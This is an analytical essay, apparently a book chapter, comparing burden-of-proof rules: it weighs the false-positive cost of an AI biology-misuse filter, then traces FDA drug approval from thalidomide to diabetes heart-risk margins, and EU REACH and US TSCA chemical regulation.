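A filter like this can stop many more scientists than attackers even if it is quite accurate. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 comes from somebody trying to make a weapon, and the filter catches 95% of those requests while blocking 2% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it stops 95 dangerous ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 210 harmless ones for every dangerous one. If retraining cuts the error rate on harmless requests to 0.2% without letting more dangerous ones through, the ratio falls to about 21 to one.

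If the model could not have helped the attackers anyway, blocking their 95 requests achieves nothing, and the scientists have still lost 20,000 answers. Under a cannot-rule-out trigger, nobody knows whether that is the case when the filter is turned on. Retraining Fable 5's filter therefore matters because it reduced C in the expected-loss rule, even though it did not settle how dangerous the model was and p remained unknown. Anthropic's plan to extend strong protections to a wider range of biological and chemical uses will raise C again, unless its filters become more precise at the same rate.

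## Drug approval: proof before sale

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own triggers and judged their own evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged American drug makers' evidence since 1938, and since 1962 the companies have needed its approval before selling a new drug.

### From silence to approval

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required makers to send the FDA their safety tests before selling a new drug. A maker's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period, to 180 days at most.

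The Act let the FDA refuse a drug because it had too little information to judge its safety, so inconclusive evidence counted against the maker. But the maker bore this burden of proof only if the agency acted, because the drug went on sale if officials did nothing.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She thought the evidence was inadequate on long-term toxicity and on how the body absorbed the drug, and told Merrell its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60-day review period began again. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numbness and tingling after months on the drug. She asked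 Merrell about nerve damage, and then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which the company did not have.

That November a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborn babies. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey had kept it off the American market for 14 months before anybody showed that it caused birth defects. For the first five of those months she had no evidence of harm, only gaps in the file, so a rule that required a positive finding of harm would have given her no grounds to withhold approval during that time.

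The protection was incomplete because the Act put few limits on distributing drugs for testing. Merrell had supplied about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, and officials later identified 17 affected children in the United States. As with Anthropic's contractor platforms, the danger came through a route the safeguard did not cover.

Congress amended the Act in October 1962. A new drug now needed the FDA's affirmative approval, so a maker could no longer gain the right to sell it by waiting out the agency's review period. The maker also had to show that the drug worked, by "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. Requiring proof of effectiveness was a reasonable response to a safety disaster, because every drug carries some risk, and a drug that does nothing has no benefit to set against it.

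### A margin for heart risk

The law requires proof of safety but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. In 2008 the FDA set a numerical limit for one danger of type 2 diabetes drugs.

The FDA had been approving diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. Lower blood sugar protects the eyes and kidneys, but most deaths among these patients come from heart disease and strokes, and the evidence that lowering blood sugar helps prevent those was weaker. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and found 43% more heart attacks than in the comparison groups. Earlier warnings included the trials of muraglitazar, an experimental drug, in which 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 others (FDA,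 2018).

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document, advised drug makers to show before approval that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. This ratio is the rate of cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

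If an upper limit is the only test, a drug can pass even when a trial has shown that it causes moderate harm. Suppose a very large trial gives an estimate of 1.5 with an upper end just under 1.8. The lower end is then about 1.25, so the trial has shown that the drug is harmful, but the drug still passes. The FDA anticipated this and wrote that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring whatever the upper end was. A rule that triggers safeguards when a trial cannot rule out a set level of harm therefore needs a second rule that triggers them when a trial finds harm.

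### How many heart attacks it takes

The width of the interval depends on the number of events in the trial, and only indirectly on the number of patients. With two groups of equal size and D events between them, the natural logarithm of the observed ratio has a standard error of about 2/√D. The drug passes if

ln(observed ratio) + 1.96 × 2/√D < ln(margin).

If the drug really has no effect, the observed logarithm will vary around zero. For the drug to pass nine times out of ten, the highest passing result has to be 1.282 standard errors above zero. This gives

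D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln margin)².

| Margin | Events needed | Highest observed ratio that passes | Chance of passing if the drug raises risk by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 21% |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 2.5% |

Drug makers used these numbers to plan their trials. According to the FDA, the semaglutide trial meant to exclude 1.8 had a target of at least 122 events. *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the planners of a sitagliptin trial expected about 611 events.

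The first stage was thus a test for large harms. It would let through almost half of the drugs that raised the risk by 30%, which was tolerable only because a stricter test followed. The stricter test needs a much larger trial because its margin is much closer to 1. If 2% of patients have an event each year, observing 611 events takes about 30,000 patient-years, or 10,000 people followed for three years. Drug makers recruited patients who already had heart disease because such patients have events more often.

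Earlier drug programmes had recorded far fewer events. The FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events in the original trials of saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. With 40 events divided evenly between two equal groups, the confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.86, so even a drug with no apparent effect would have failed the 1.8 test. A trigger that required a positive finding would also have done badly, because 40 events give only about a 13% chance of detecting a 30% increase in risk. With 611 events that chance is 90%, and the two triggers would seldom disagree about a drug that dangerous. The main achievement of the 2008 rule was to get that many events collected.

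Alogliptin had the thinnest evidence of the three. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the FDA had indicated it might not approve the drug because the cardiovascular data were insufficient. Its maker, Takeda, had applied before the guidance existed. The FDA approved alogliptin in 2013, and the large trial that followed found no increase in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. Missing data had also delayed thalidomide, and nobody could have told from the two applications which drug would prove dangerous.

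### What the trials found

By October 2018, drug makers had completed eight trials under the guidance, and none showed an increase in the events the guidance was meant to detect. The most important results concerned other effects of the drugs.

| Drug | Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | No increase | Hospital stays for heart failure: ratio 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |
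| Alogliptin | No increase | Hospital stays for heart failure: ratio 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58) |
| Sitagliptin | No increase | No sign of added heart failure |
| Empagliflozin | 14% fewer | 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths |
| Liraglutide | 13% fewer | Slightly more complications of diabetic eye disease |
| Semaglutide | 26% fewer | Slightly more complications of diabetic eye disease |
| Canagliflozin | Fewer | Amputations: ratio 1.97 (1.41 to 2.75) |

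A trial designed to rule out harm can also reveal a benefit if the upper end of the interval falls below 1. For semaglutide, Wiki Journal Club's *SUSTAIN 6* gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.95. The trial had to follow its last patient for two years, so it collected about 250 events, twice its target. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Sharma, Pagidipati and colleagues, 2020) reports that such results led regulators to recognise glucose-lowering drugs as protection against cardiovascular disease for the first time.

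The rule deserves some of the credit. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) reports interviews with ten specialists, including Silvio Inzucchi, who had helped run the empagliflozin trial. He had called such trials an enormous waste when nobody suspected harm, but he came to think that this one might never have happened without the guidance. The paper also points out that a maker expecting a benefit could have paid for the trial anyway. Still, the usual comparison of harms prevented with costs imposed leaves out what people learn from the trials, and in this case that was probably worth more than the reassurance about safety.

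Saxagliptin passed despite the heart-failure finding because heart failure was not among the events that makers had to count, which shows the limits of naming a danger in advance. The FDA described the result as only nominally significant, since a trial that tracks many outcomes will turn up some differences by chance. Alogliptin's interval falls in a zone of ambiguity. It includes 1, so a positive-finding trigger would have cleared the drug, but it extends to 1.58, so the drug would have failed a 1.3 margin for heart failure if there had been one. AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes* reports that the FDA later added information about heart failure to saxagliptin's label. The data on saxagliptin and heart failure were available only because of a 16,492-person trial run mainly for another purpose.

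### Why the FDA withdrew the rule

Hirshberg and Katz, in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, put the cost of these trials at hundreds of millions of dollars. Both worked for AstraZeneca, which was paying for one of the trials. The first six trials with reported results enrolled almost 50,000 patients.

The guidance had not strictly required this, since it was formally a recommendation and allowed makers to pool the results of their ordinary trials. But Regier and colleagues found that every new type of diabetes drug approved since 2008 had gone through a dedicated outcome trial. They also thought the burden was driving investment out of diabetes, and noted that Bristol-Myers Squibb had left the field. Their employer does business with diabetes companies. The American Diabetes Association rejected the claim that the trials discouraged development, but accepted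 that they added to the cost of drugs.

Critics also complained that the concern behind the guidance had eased, since the FDA lifted its special restrictions on rosiglitazone after a further review of the evidence. This weakens the guidance less than it seems to. The case for it was that nobody could tell whether these drugs were safe for the heart, which was true whether or not rosiglitazone was dangerous.

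The two stages also interfered with each other. A maker could use early results from an unfinished trial to pass the 1.8 test, but those results could spoil the rest of the trial if they became widely known. Sanofi withdrew an application in 2013 to avoid that risk.

In October 2018 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether makers should have to exclude an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, "regardless of the presence or absence of a signal". The advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep this requirement, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most members wanted to replace the two stages, and many favoured a single margin before approval, such as 1.5. Sharma and colleagues, reporting on a separate meeting of researchers, companies and regulators, recommended keeping only the 1.3 margin.

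The FDA went further than either group. In March 2020 it withdrew the 2008 guidance and issued a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), with no margin. It instead asked makers to collect at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug in their late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for at least two years. The trials should include at least 600 people with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with chronic kidney disease. Before 2008, the agency generally required far less, 300 to 600 patients for six months, according to *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Granger and Sharma, 2020).

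The agency's main reason was that no trial had found an increased risk of the events in question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight such results are consistent with up to 31% of new diabetes drugs being harmful (by the calculation behind the rule of three), and the eight drugs came from only three classes. A majority of the advisers also said that nobody knew how these drugs affected the heart, and that each should therefore be judged on its own evidence.

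The new numbers are not an adequate substitute for the old margin. If 1% of patients have an event each year and the comparison group is as large as the treated one, 4,000 patient-years on the drug will produce about 80 events in all. A trial of a harmless drug would then exclude a risk ratio of 1.8 about three times in four, but 1.3 only about once in five. The draft lets the FDA ask for enough events to exclude a meaningful risk when there is a specific concern. As in Noah Sachs's scheme, the burden shifts only after an initial sign of hazard, so the FDA will catch dangers that appear early but may miss others.

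Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people take the drug. Among a million patients with a 2% yearly risk, a 30% increase means 6,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths a year. Suppose a $300 million trial has a 5% chance of revealing this danger in a drug that patients would otherwise take for ten years. The trial would prevent 3,000 events on average, at $100,000 each. If the chance is only 0.5%, the cost rises to $1 million per event. The case for testing every new drug was strong in 2008, but it is weaker for the fifth drug in a class whose first four have passed. For a drug that works in a new way, the FDA probably gave up too much.

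The FDA has never finalized the draft and in May 2026 still listed it as "Not for implementation", although the rule it replaced had been gone for six years. The Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs* reported that drug companies had objected to 4,000 patient-years as too many.

Large heart trials have continued because a proven benefit helps to sell a drug, as advisers predicted in 2018, according to Scrip's *Diabetes Drug CV Outcomes Trials May Be Needed For Market Success*. Smith (2026), in *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes*, describes a trial of 13,299 people that compared tirzepatide with dulaglutide, a rival drug already known to protect the heart. Tirzepatide did at least about as well, with a ratio of 0.92, and the FDA approved it for reducing cardiovascular risk. It is the first drug of its dual-acting type to win that approval, according to Ferruggia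 (2026) in *Recap*. Competition gives a company a reason to run such a trial if it expects good results and to avoid one if it privately doubts its drug, whereas the 2008 rule required testing in both cases.

### The drug lag

The oldest objection to proof before sale is that it delays some drugs and keeps others from ever reaching patients. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict that, without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 40 new medicines a year, roughly the earlier average. The actual number was about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs had been mostly useless, and estimated that the amendments harmed consumers, on net, as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases would have. In the same year, the pharmacologist William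 Wardell showed that many drugs had reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law was evidently making discovery harder, but the larger fall in the United States suggests that the law also had a substantial effect.

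A second reply is that a test of effectiveness is supposed to reduce the number of drugs. Peltzman judged usefulness mainly from sales, assuming that doctors stop prescribing what does not work. The FDA checked effectiveness more directly, because the amendments also applied to drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. By 1984 it had reviewed about 3,400 of these products and found more than 1,000 ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades. Sales are therefore a poor guide to whether a medicine works, and Peltzman's estimate of the harm is probably too high.

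Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the lag was therefore time spent waiting for review, which Congress could shorten without lowering the standard of proof. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs did. A deadline puts reviewers back under some of the pressure they faced under the 1938 Act, even though a drug is no longer approved automatically when the FDA fails to act in time.

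The objection is strongest where patients are dying and have no alternative. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how often a regulator should be willing to approve a useless drug, given the harm done by each kind of mistake. The conventional limit is 2.5% of useless drugs tested, but for pancreatic cancer they calculated a limit of roughly 25%. Their calculation again uses the expected-loss rule, with the delay counted as part of C. It supports a lower standard of proof for some diseases, but it supports the critics of the diabetes rule much less, since most diabetic patients had a dozen other drugs to choose from.

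### When proof may come after sale

The FDA had already begun to lower the standard for serious diseases. In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, it created accelerated approval, which lets a maker sell a drug for a serious condition if trials show an effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

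Once the drug is on sale, the maker's incentives reverse. A confirmatory trial costs money and might end a profitable business, so the company has no financial reason to hurry. Patients also have less reason to join a trial, where they might receive a placebo, if a doctor can prescribe the drug. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still lacked completed confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had missed their original completion dates.

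Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, shows how long the process could take. The FDA approved it in February 2011. The confirmatory trial had already begun, but it recruited most of its 1,700 women outside the United States and reported only in 2019. The trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, the company contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

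In those years the burden of proof had in effect shifted to the FDA. Weak evidence would have kept Makena off the market before approval, but afterwards the drug stayed on sale despite weak evidence because the FDA had to build a case and win a hearing to remove it. Accelerated approval starts as a cannot-rule-out trigger with a low standard of proof and, once sales begin, works much more like a positive-finding trigger.

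In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval, and to set targets for the trial's recruitment and completion. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and they break the law if they do not pursue the trial with due diligence. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug whose trial fails or never finishes.

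The first of these powers is probably the most valuable. The diabetes rule also let makers finish their proof after their drugs went on sale, and they generally did, largely because many had started the big trial early to pass the 1.8 test. By approval, they had already recruited patients and spent much of the money. Under the 2022 law, however, a drug whose confirmatory trial is late still stays on sale until the FDA acts against it.

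## Industrial chemicals: "no data, no market"

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to win approval before selling a new medicine. The law it passed for industrial chemicals in 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), was much more lenient. It put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of regulating solvents, dyes, flame retardants and thousands of other products, but left most of the burden of proof with the agency. About 62,000 chemicals already on sale could stay on the market without new tests.

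### The trap in the 1976 Act

To make a company test one of those chemicals, the EPA had to find that existing information was insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was reaching people or the environment in substantial quantities. It then had to issue a formal rule, which could take years. The agency therefore needed evidence of risk or exposure before it could demand tests for risk, and it often had neither for a chemical nobody had studied. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

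The rules for new chemicals were only a little stricter. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began production and hand over any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. Only about 15% of notices included health or safety data, according to the same audit, so EPA scientists usually estimated a new chemical's toxicity by comparing it with similar chemicals they knew. If the agency did nothing within the review period, the company could go ahead, as drug makers could under the 1938 Act.

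The EPA sometimes failed to restrict a chemical even when it had plentiful evidence. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder restrictions would be inadequate. After that, the EPA made little use of its power to restrict existing chemicals.

### What a European manufacturer has to submit

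The European Union reversed the default with REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, in force since 2007. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) is headed "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before making or selling it in the EU. The duty also covers chemicals already on the market for decades. Companies had until 2010 to register most of the largest-volume substances, until 2013 for those above 100 tonnes a year, and until 2018 for the rest.

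The more of a chemical a company makes or imports, the more it must show. Each band in the table includes the requirements of the bands above it.

| Tonnes per year | Examples of what the law adds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin irritation, a mutation test in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a report on how people can use the substance safely |
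| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study, a study of harm to the unborn, long-term effects on water life |
| Over 1,000 | A fuller study of reproduction, a second study of harm to the unborn |

Tonnage is a rough substitute for exposure, and it also determines whether a company can afford the tests. Suppose a full set of tests costs €2 million and the company sells the substance for ten years. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the tests add €0.20 to the cost of a kilogram, but at 5 tonnes they add €40. The drawback of tying tests to tonnage is that a very toxic chemical sold in small amounts gets few of them.

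Registering a chemical requires submitting data, but registration is not a finding that the chemical is safe. In the legal terms used earlier, it imposes a burden of production. Officials who want to act on the data must use one of three other procedures, and the burden of proof differs among them.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A company makes or imports at least a tonne a year | The company submits data and need not convince anyone |
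| Evaluation | ECHA selects a file, or a national authority has a concern about a substance | Officials identify what is missing and demand it |
| Authorisation | Officials have listed the substance for its serious hazards, such as causing cancer | The company shows that it controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists |
| Restriction | Officials believe a use poses an unacceptable risk | Officials make the case for a ban or limit |

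Only authorisation has every part of a cannot-rule-out trigger, because it bans a substance by default and requires the company to justify an exception. But officials must still establish a hazard first, as in Noah Sachs's scheme. Restriction is a positive-finding trigger. So although Article 1 describes REACH as resting on the precautionary principle, a company can usually keep selling a registered substance when the evidence is inconclusive, provided it is on neither the authorisation list nor the restriction list.

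### Complete files with inadequate data

ECHA normally has three weeks to check whether a registration file is complete, and the law excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. If the company hears nothing in that time, it can start production. Software did the whole check until June 2016, when ECHA added a manual review of items that software could not assess, such as reasons for leaving out a test. The regulation's preamble, reproduced by reachonline.eu, describes closer examination as a "follow-up to registration", so it happens when the substance is already on the market.

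The German Environment Agency and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) checked 1,814 files that companies had submitted on substances above 1,000 tonnes a year. Umweltbundesamt's *Chemicals Regulation REACH* (2015) reports the first results. The auditors found that 58% of the files failed at least one of the seven requirements they checked, and 27% failed two or more. They classed almost all the others as "complex" because the company had given a reason for omitting a test or had used data on another substance, and the auditors had not yet judged whether that was justified. Only one file met every requirement outright.

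The 58% figure counts a file as deficient if any part of it is. If each of seven requirements failed independently in only 12% of files, 59% of files would have at least one gap. Later rounds instead reported averages for each requirement. BfR (2018) gave interim results from more than 3,800 files.

| Tonnes per year | Met the requirement | Did not meet it | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 31% | 32% | 37% |
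| 100 to 1,000 | 44% | 19% | 37% |

*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), the final report on the middle band, found that at least 24% of entries failed and 31% remained undecided. So not all the doubtful entries proved sound when auditors looked more closely.

If the burden of proof were really on the companies, undecided entries would count against them, and fewer than a third of the entries for the largest-volume chemicals would have passed. That would be harsh, since many entries were undecided only because the auditors lacked time to read an old or unusual study. But in practice, REACH gives a company the benefit of the doubt until someone examines its entry.

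Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reports that the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, accused companies of breaking the law. It also lists an article in which two members of the European Parliament called the affair a chemical "dieselgate", after the scandal over rigged car-emission tests. That comparison goes too far, because the carmakers had installed software to deceive regulators, while the auditors had found missing or poorly justified data and did not investigate intent.

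### Industry's reply

The German chemical industry association (VCI) rejected the first audit as largely unjustified. VCI (2015) pointed out that companies had prepared their files for a 2010 deadline, when ECHA was still writing most of its guidance and building the required software. The auditors judged the files by the guidance in force in March 2014. Newer software had replaced free text with standard fields, so some fields could look empty even though the company had supplied the information elsewhere.

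VCI also complained that the audit penalised companies for avoiding animal tests. REACH allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort, and a single reproduction study can use more than a thousand animals. Yet in the first audit, a file that lawfully relied on other evidence could at best be rated "complex". VCI's criticism of the automated screening also had some merit. The auditors acknowledged that they had not separated formal mistakes from missing science, and that 19% to 27% of the failures arose where a company had not stated that a study followed a recognised test guideline. A closer reading might have cleared some of those.

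These objections weaken the first audit's headline more than its conclusion. If every study without a stated guideline had been adequate, about three-quarters of the failures would remain. The complaint about guidance explains why a file was poor in 2010, but companies must keep their files up to date, and people were still being exposed to the chemicals in 2014. VCI replied that its members updated important safety information at once and left laborious format changes until they had something new to add.

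ECHA's own checks supported the audits' findings. CIRS Group's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018) reproduces the agency's statement that most of the files it checked needed better safety information. ECHA concentrates on the substances that matter most for health and the environment, so its failure rate does not apply to all files. ECHA also reported that most companies supplied the missing data once it issued a formal decision. That supports VCI's claim that firms cooperate when told exactly what to do, but it also means that many did not provide the data until they were told to.

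### Inference in place of tests

The German auditors' later work focused mostly on the reasons companies gave for not testing. BfR found that companies departed from the standard tests in about 70% of the entries it assessed, and in as many as 93% for one requirement. Instead of running a standard test, a company can argue that nobody will be exposed to the substance, use a computer model that predicts toxicity from molecular structure, or combine several weak studies into one argument. The most important method here is read-across, in which the company infers the properties of its substance from tests on a similar one.

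In a read-across argument, the company finds a related substance with a reliable study, explains why the two should behave alike, and applies the result to its own product. The explanation is the hard part. Under REACH, it can be that the substances share a chemical group that determines their behaviour, that the body or the environment turns them into the same chemicals, or that their potency changes in a regular pattern across a family.

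The solvent hexane shows how such an argument can fail. Pentane has one carbon atom fewer and heptane has one more, and neither is known for causing serious nerve damage. Hexane does cause it, because the body converts it into a compound that attacks nerves. A company that had tests on pentane and heptane and assumed a regular pattern would have predicted that hexane was safe for nerves too. An argument from similar structure therefore also needs evidence about how the substance acts in the body.

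*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) checked whether companies had met the formal conditions for these substitutes. Depending on the requirement, between 12% and 61% of the entries for the largest-volume chemicals lacked essential information or needed amendment. Companies often failed to justify or document read-across properly, and many gave insufficient reasons for leaving out a test. The auditors did not assess whether each comparison between substances was scientifically right, which would have taken far longer, so an entry could pass and still rest on a mistaken inference.

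They also found read-across that companies had not declared. Among the main studies they examined that were not openly based on another substance, 28% used a test material that did not match the registered substance. Some of these may have been reasonable comparisons that lacked an explanation, but a reader of the file would have taken the result for a direct test of the registered substance.

In 266 of the 1,814 files, companies had not described how the substance could reach the environment, although its known hazards made this description compulsory. Without it, even perfect toxicity data cannot establish that the substance is used safely, because the risk depends on the dose.

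The auditors' percentages measure how often companies had failed to supply the data REACH requires before a chemical can be sold, not how many of the chemicals are dangerous. The auditors warned against treating the percentages as official rates of lawbreaking, because ECHA's official checks use a different method.

Refusing all inference would be a mistake, since it would require a great deal of money and many animals to learn what chemists can often predict. The problem is letting the company choose the inference and sell the product before anyone has judged whether that inference is sound. The company can then sell the product on the basis of a weak argument just as it could with a good study, and the argument costs much less.

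### Why a thin file could pay

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band. Suppose a missing study costs S, the chance of a check is q, and a company caught without the study has to pay for it and also pay a penalty F. Leaving it out costs q × (S + F) on average, while doing it costs S. Honest compliance is therefore cheaper only if

F > S × (1 − q)/q.

To deter a company from leaving out a study, the penalty has to exceed 19 times the study's cost if the chance of a check is 5%, or 4 times if it is 20%. If there is no penalty and the company only has to do the study later, leaving it out always has the lower expected cost. The real incentive to leave studies out was somewhat weaker, because ECHA checked suspicious files more often and many companies cared about their reputation or shared the cost of tests with others registering the same substance.

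VCI argued that authorities should use existing penalties before anyone added more, citing German law, under which a person who puts false or incomplete information in a registration can face up to two years in prison. But ECHA cannot impose these penalties. If a company ignores its decision, the agency refers the matter to national authorities, which decide what to do. The registration usually remains valid in the meantime.

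ECHA has seldom revoked a registration. It can reject one that fails the completeness check, but REACH does not expressly allow it to cancel a registration whose data later prove inadequate. This gap matters more than the size of any fine, because losing the European market would cost most companies far more than the missing study. As with the drug Makena, the authorities have to build a case to stop sales that have already begun.

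*Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum share of registrations checked from 5% to 20%, with a deadline of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and 2027 for the others. ECHA met the first deadline. In the formula, the increase reduces the necessary penalty by almost four-fifths without requiring new tests, but it works only if a failed check leads to a penalty.

### The American rule of 2016

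Congress amended TSCA in June 2016 and removed the trap for new chemicals. The EPA must now make a finding on each one before a company can begin production, so a company can no longer proceed just because the agency hasn't objected.

If the EPA finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the agency must restrict or ban it. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present such a risk, the company can proceed. Otherwise, the EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. This applies if the chemical may present such a risk, if it will reach people or the environment in substantial quantities, or if the EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation.

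Insufficient information is therefore enough by itself to require an order. This is a clear example of a cannot-rule-out trigger, and its default is milder than a ban. An order may require gloves and respirators, forbid releases into rivers, or cap production until the company finishes a test. The company can often sell the chemical under these limits while it gathers evidence that might justify relaxing them.

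The amendments also let the EPA order tests when it needs them to review a chemical, without first finding that the chemical might be dangerous. But they did not require companies to submit a basic set of data with every notice, so American officials, who must review every new chemical, often have little data to work with. European companies, by contrast, must submit data on every substance above a tonne, but officials read only a fraction of the files closely. For chemicals already on sale, the EPA still has to show an unreasonable risk before it can restrict them.

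### Delays and the search for ways round the order

The EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical and can extend this to 180. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since 2016, and blamed the agency's poor workforce planning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told Congress that problems in the programme had caused delays, and asked for a more predictable system.

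Delay can also harm health. If a company invents a safer replacement for an older chemical, the older one stays on sale while the replacement waits for review. In the expected-loss rule, the harm the older chemical does in those months belongs in C. Combining strict rules for new products with lenient rules for old ones can thus protect the old ones from competition, as one would expect from Cass Sunstein's objection to one-sided precaution.

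Much of the delay comes from a lack of reviewers, though, and Congress can fix that without changing the burden of proof. Company fees pay for roughly a quarter of the new-chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). If the programme could just keep pace with new notices and then lost a quarter of its capacity, it would have a year's worth of notices waiting after four years.

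The EPA has also looked for ways to avoid issuing orders. The law requires it to consider reasonably foreseeable uses of a chemical as well as those the company intends. For several years, the agency often covered the foreseeable uses with a separate rule that required companies to notify it before starting them. It then found the intended uses unlikely to present an unreasonable risk and let the chemical go ahead without an order. A rule has the advantage of binding every company, while an order binds only the one that receives it. But unlike an order, the rule does not make the original company run a test. The agency abandoned this approach in March 2021.

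Disputes over individual approvals continued. In August 2026, two non-governmental organisations asked a federal appeals court to review the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

### Both laws in late 2026

In 2020 the European Commission promised to revise REACH. Its ideas included a ten-year limit on registrations and an express power to revoke deficient ones. Either would have given companies a reason to correct old files before they were checked. But the Commission's internal review board rejected a first version in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that she did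 not want to reopen the law when companies needed certainty.

C&I's *EU REACH regulation* reports that VCI welcomed the decision and called for less bureaucracy, while the Commission promised to simplify REACH by other means and improve enforcement. According to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026), the Commission can make minor changes without consulting the European Parliament or the Council of the EU. It could therefore adjust technical requirements, but it would probably need legislation to gain a new power to take products off the market.

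The EU has continued to restrict chemicals under the existing law. By July 2026, the Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had 6 more in their final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026). dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026) reported that ECHA backed a far-reaching restriction on PFAS in November. PFAS are a family of thousands of fluorine-based chemicals, many of which break down extremely slowly. Five countries had proposed the restriction almost four years earlier, in January 2023, and the Commission still had to act.

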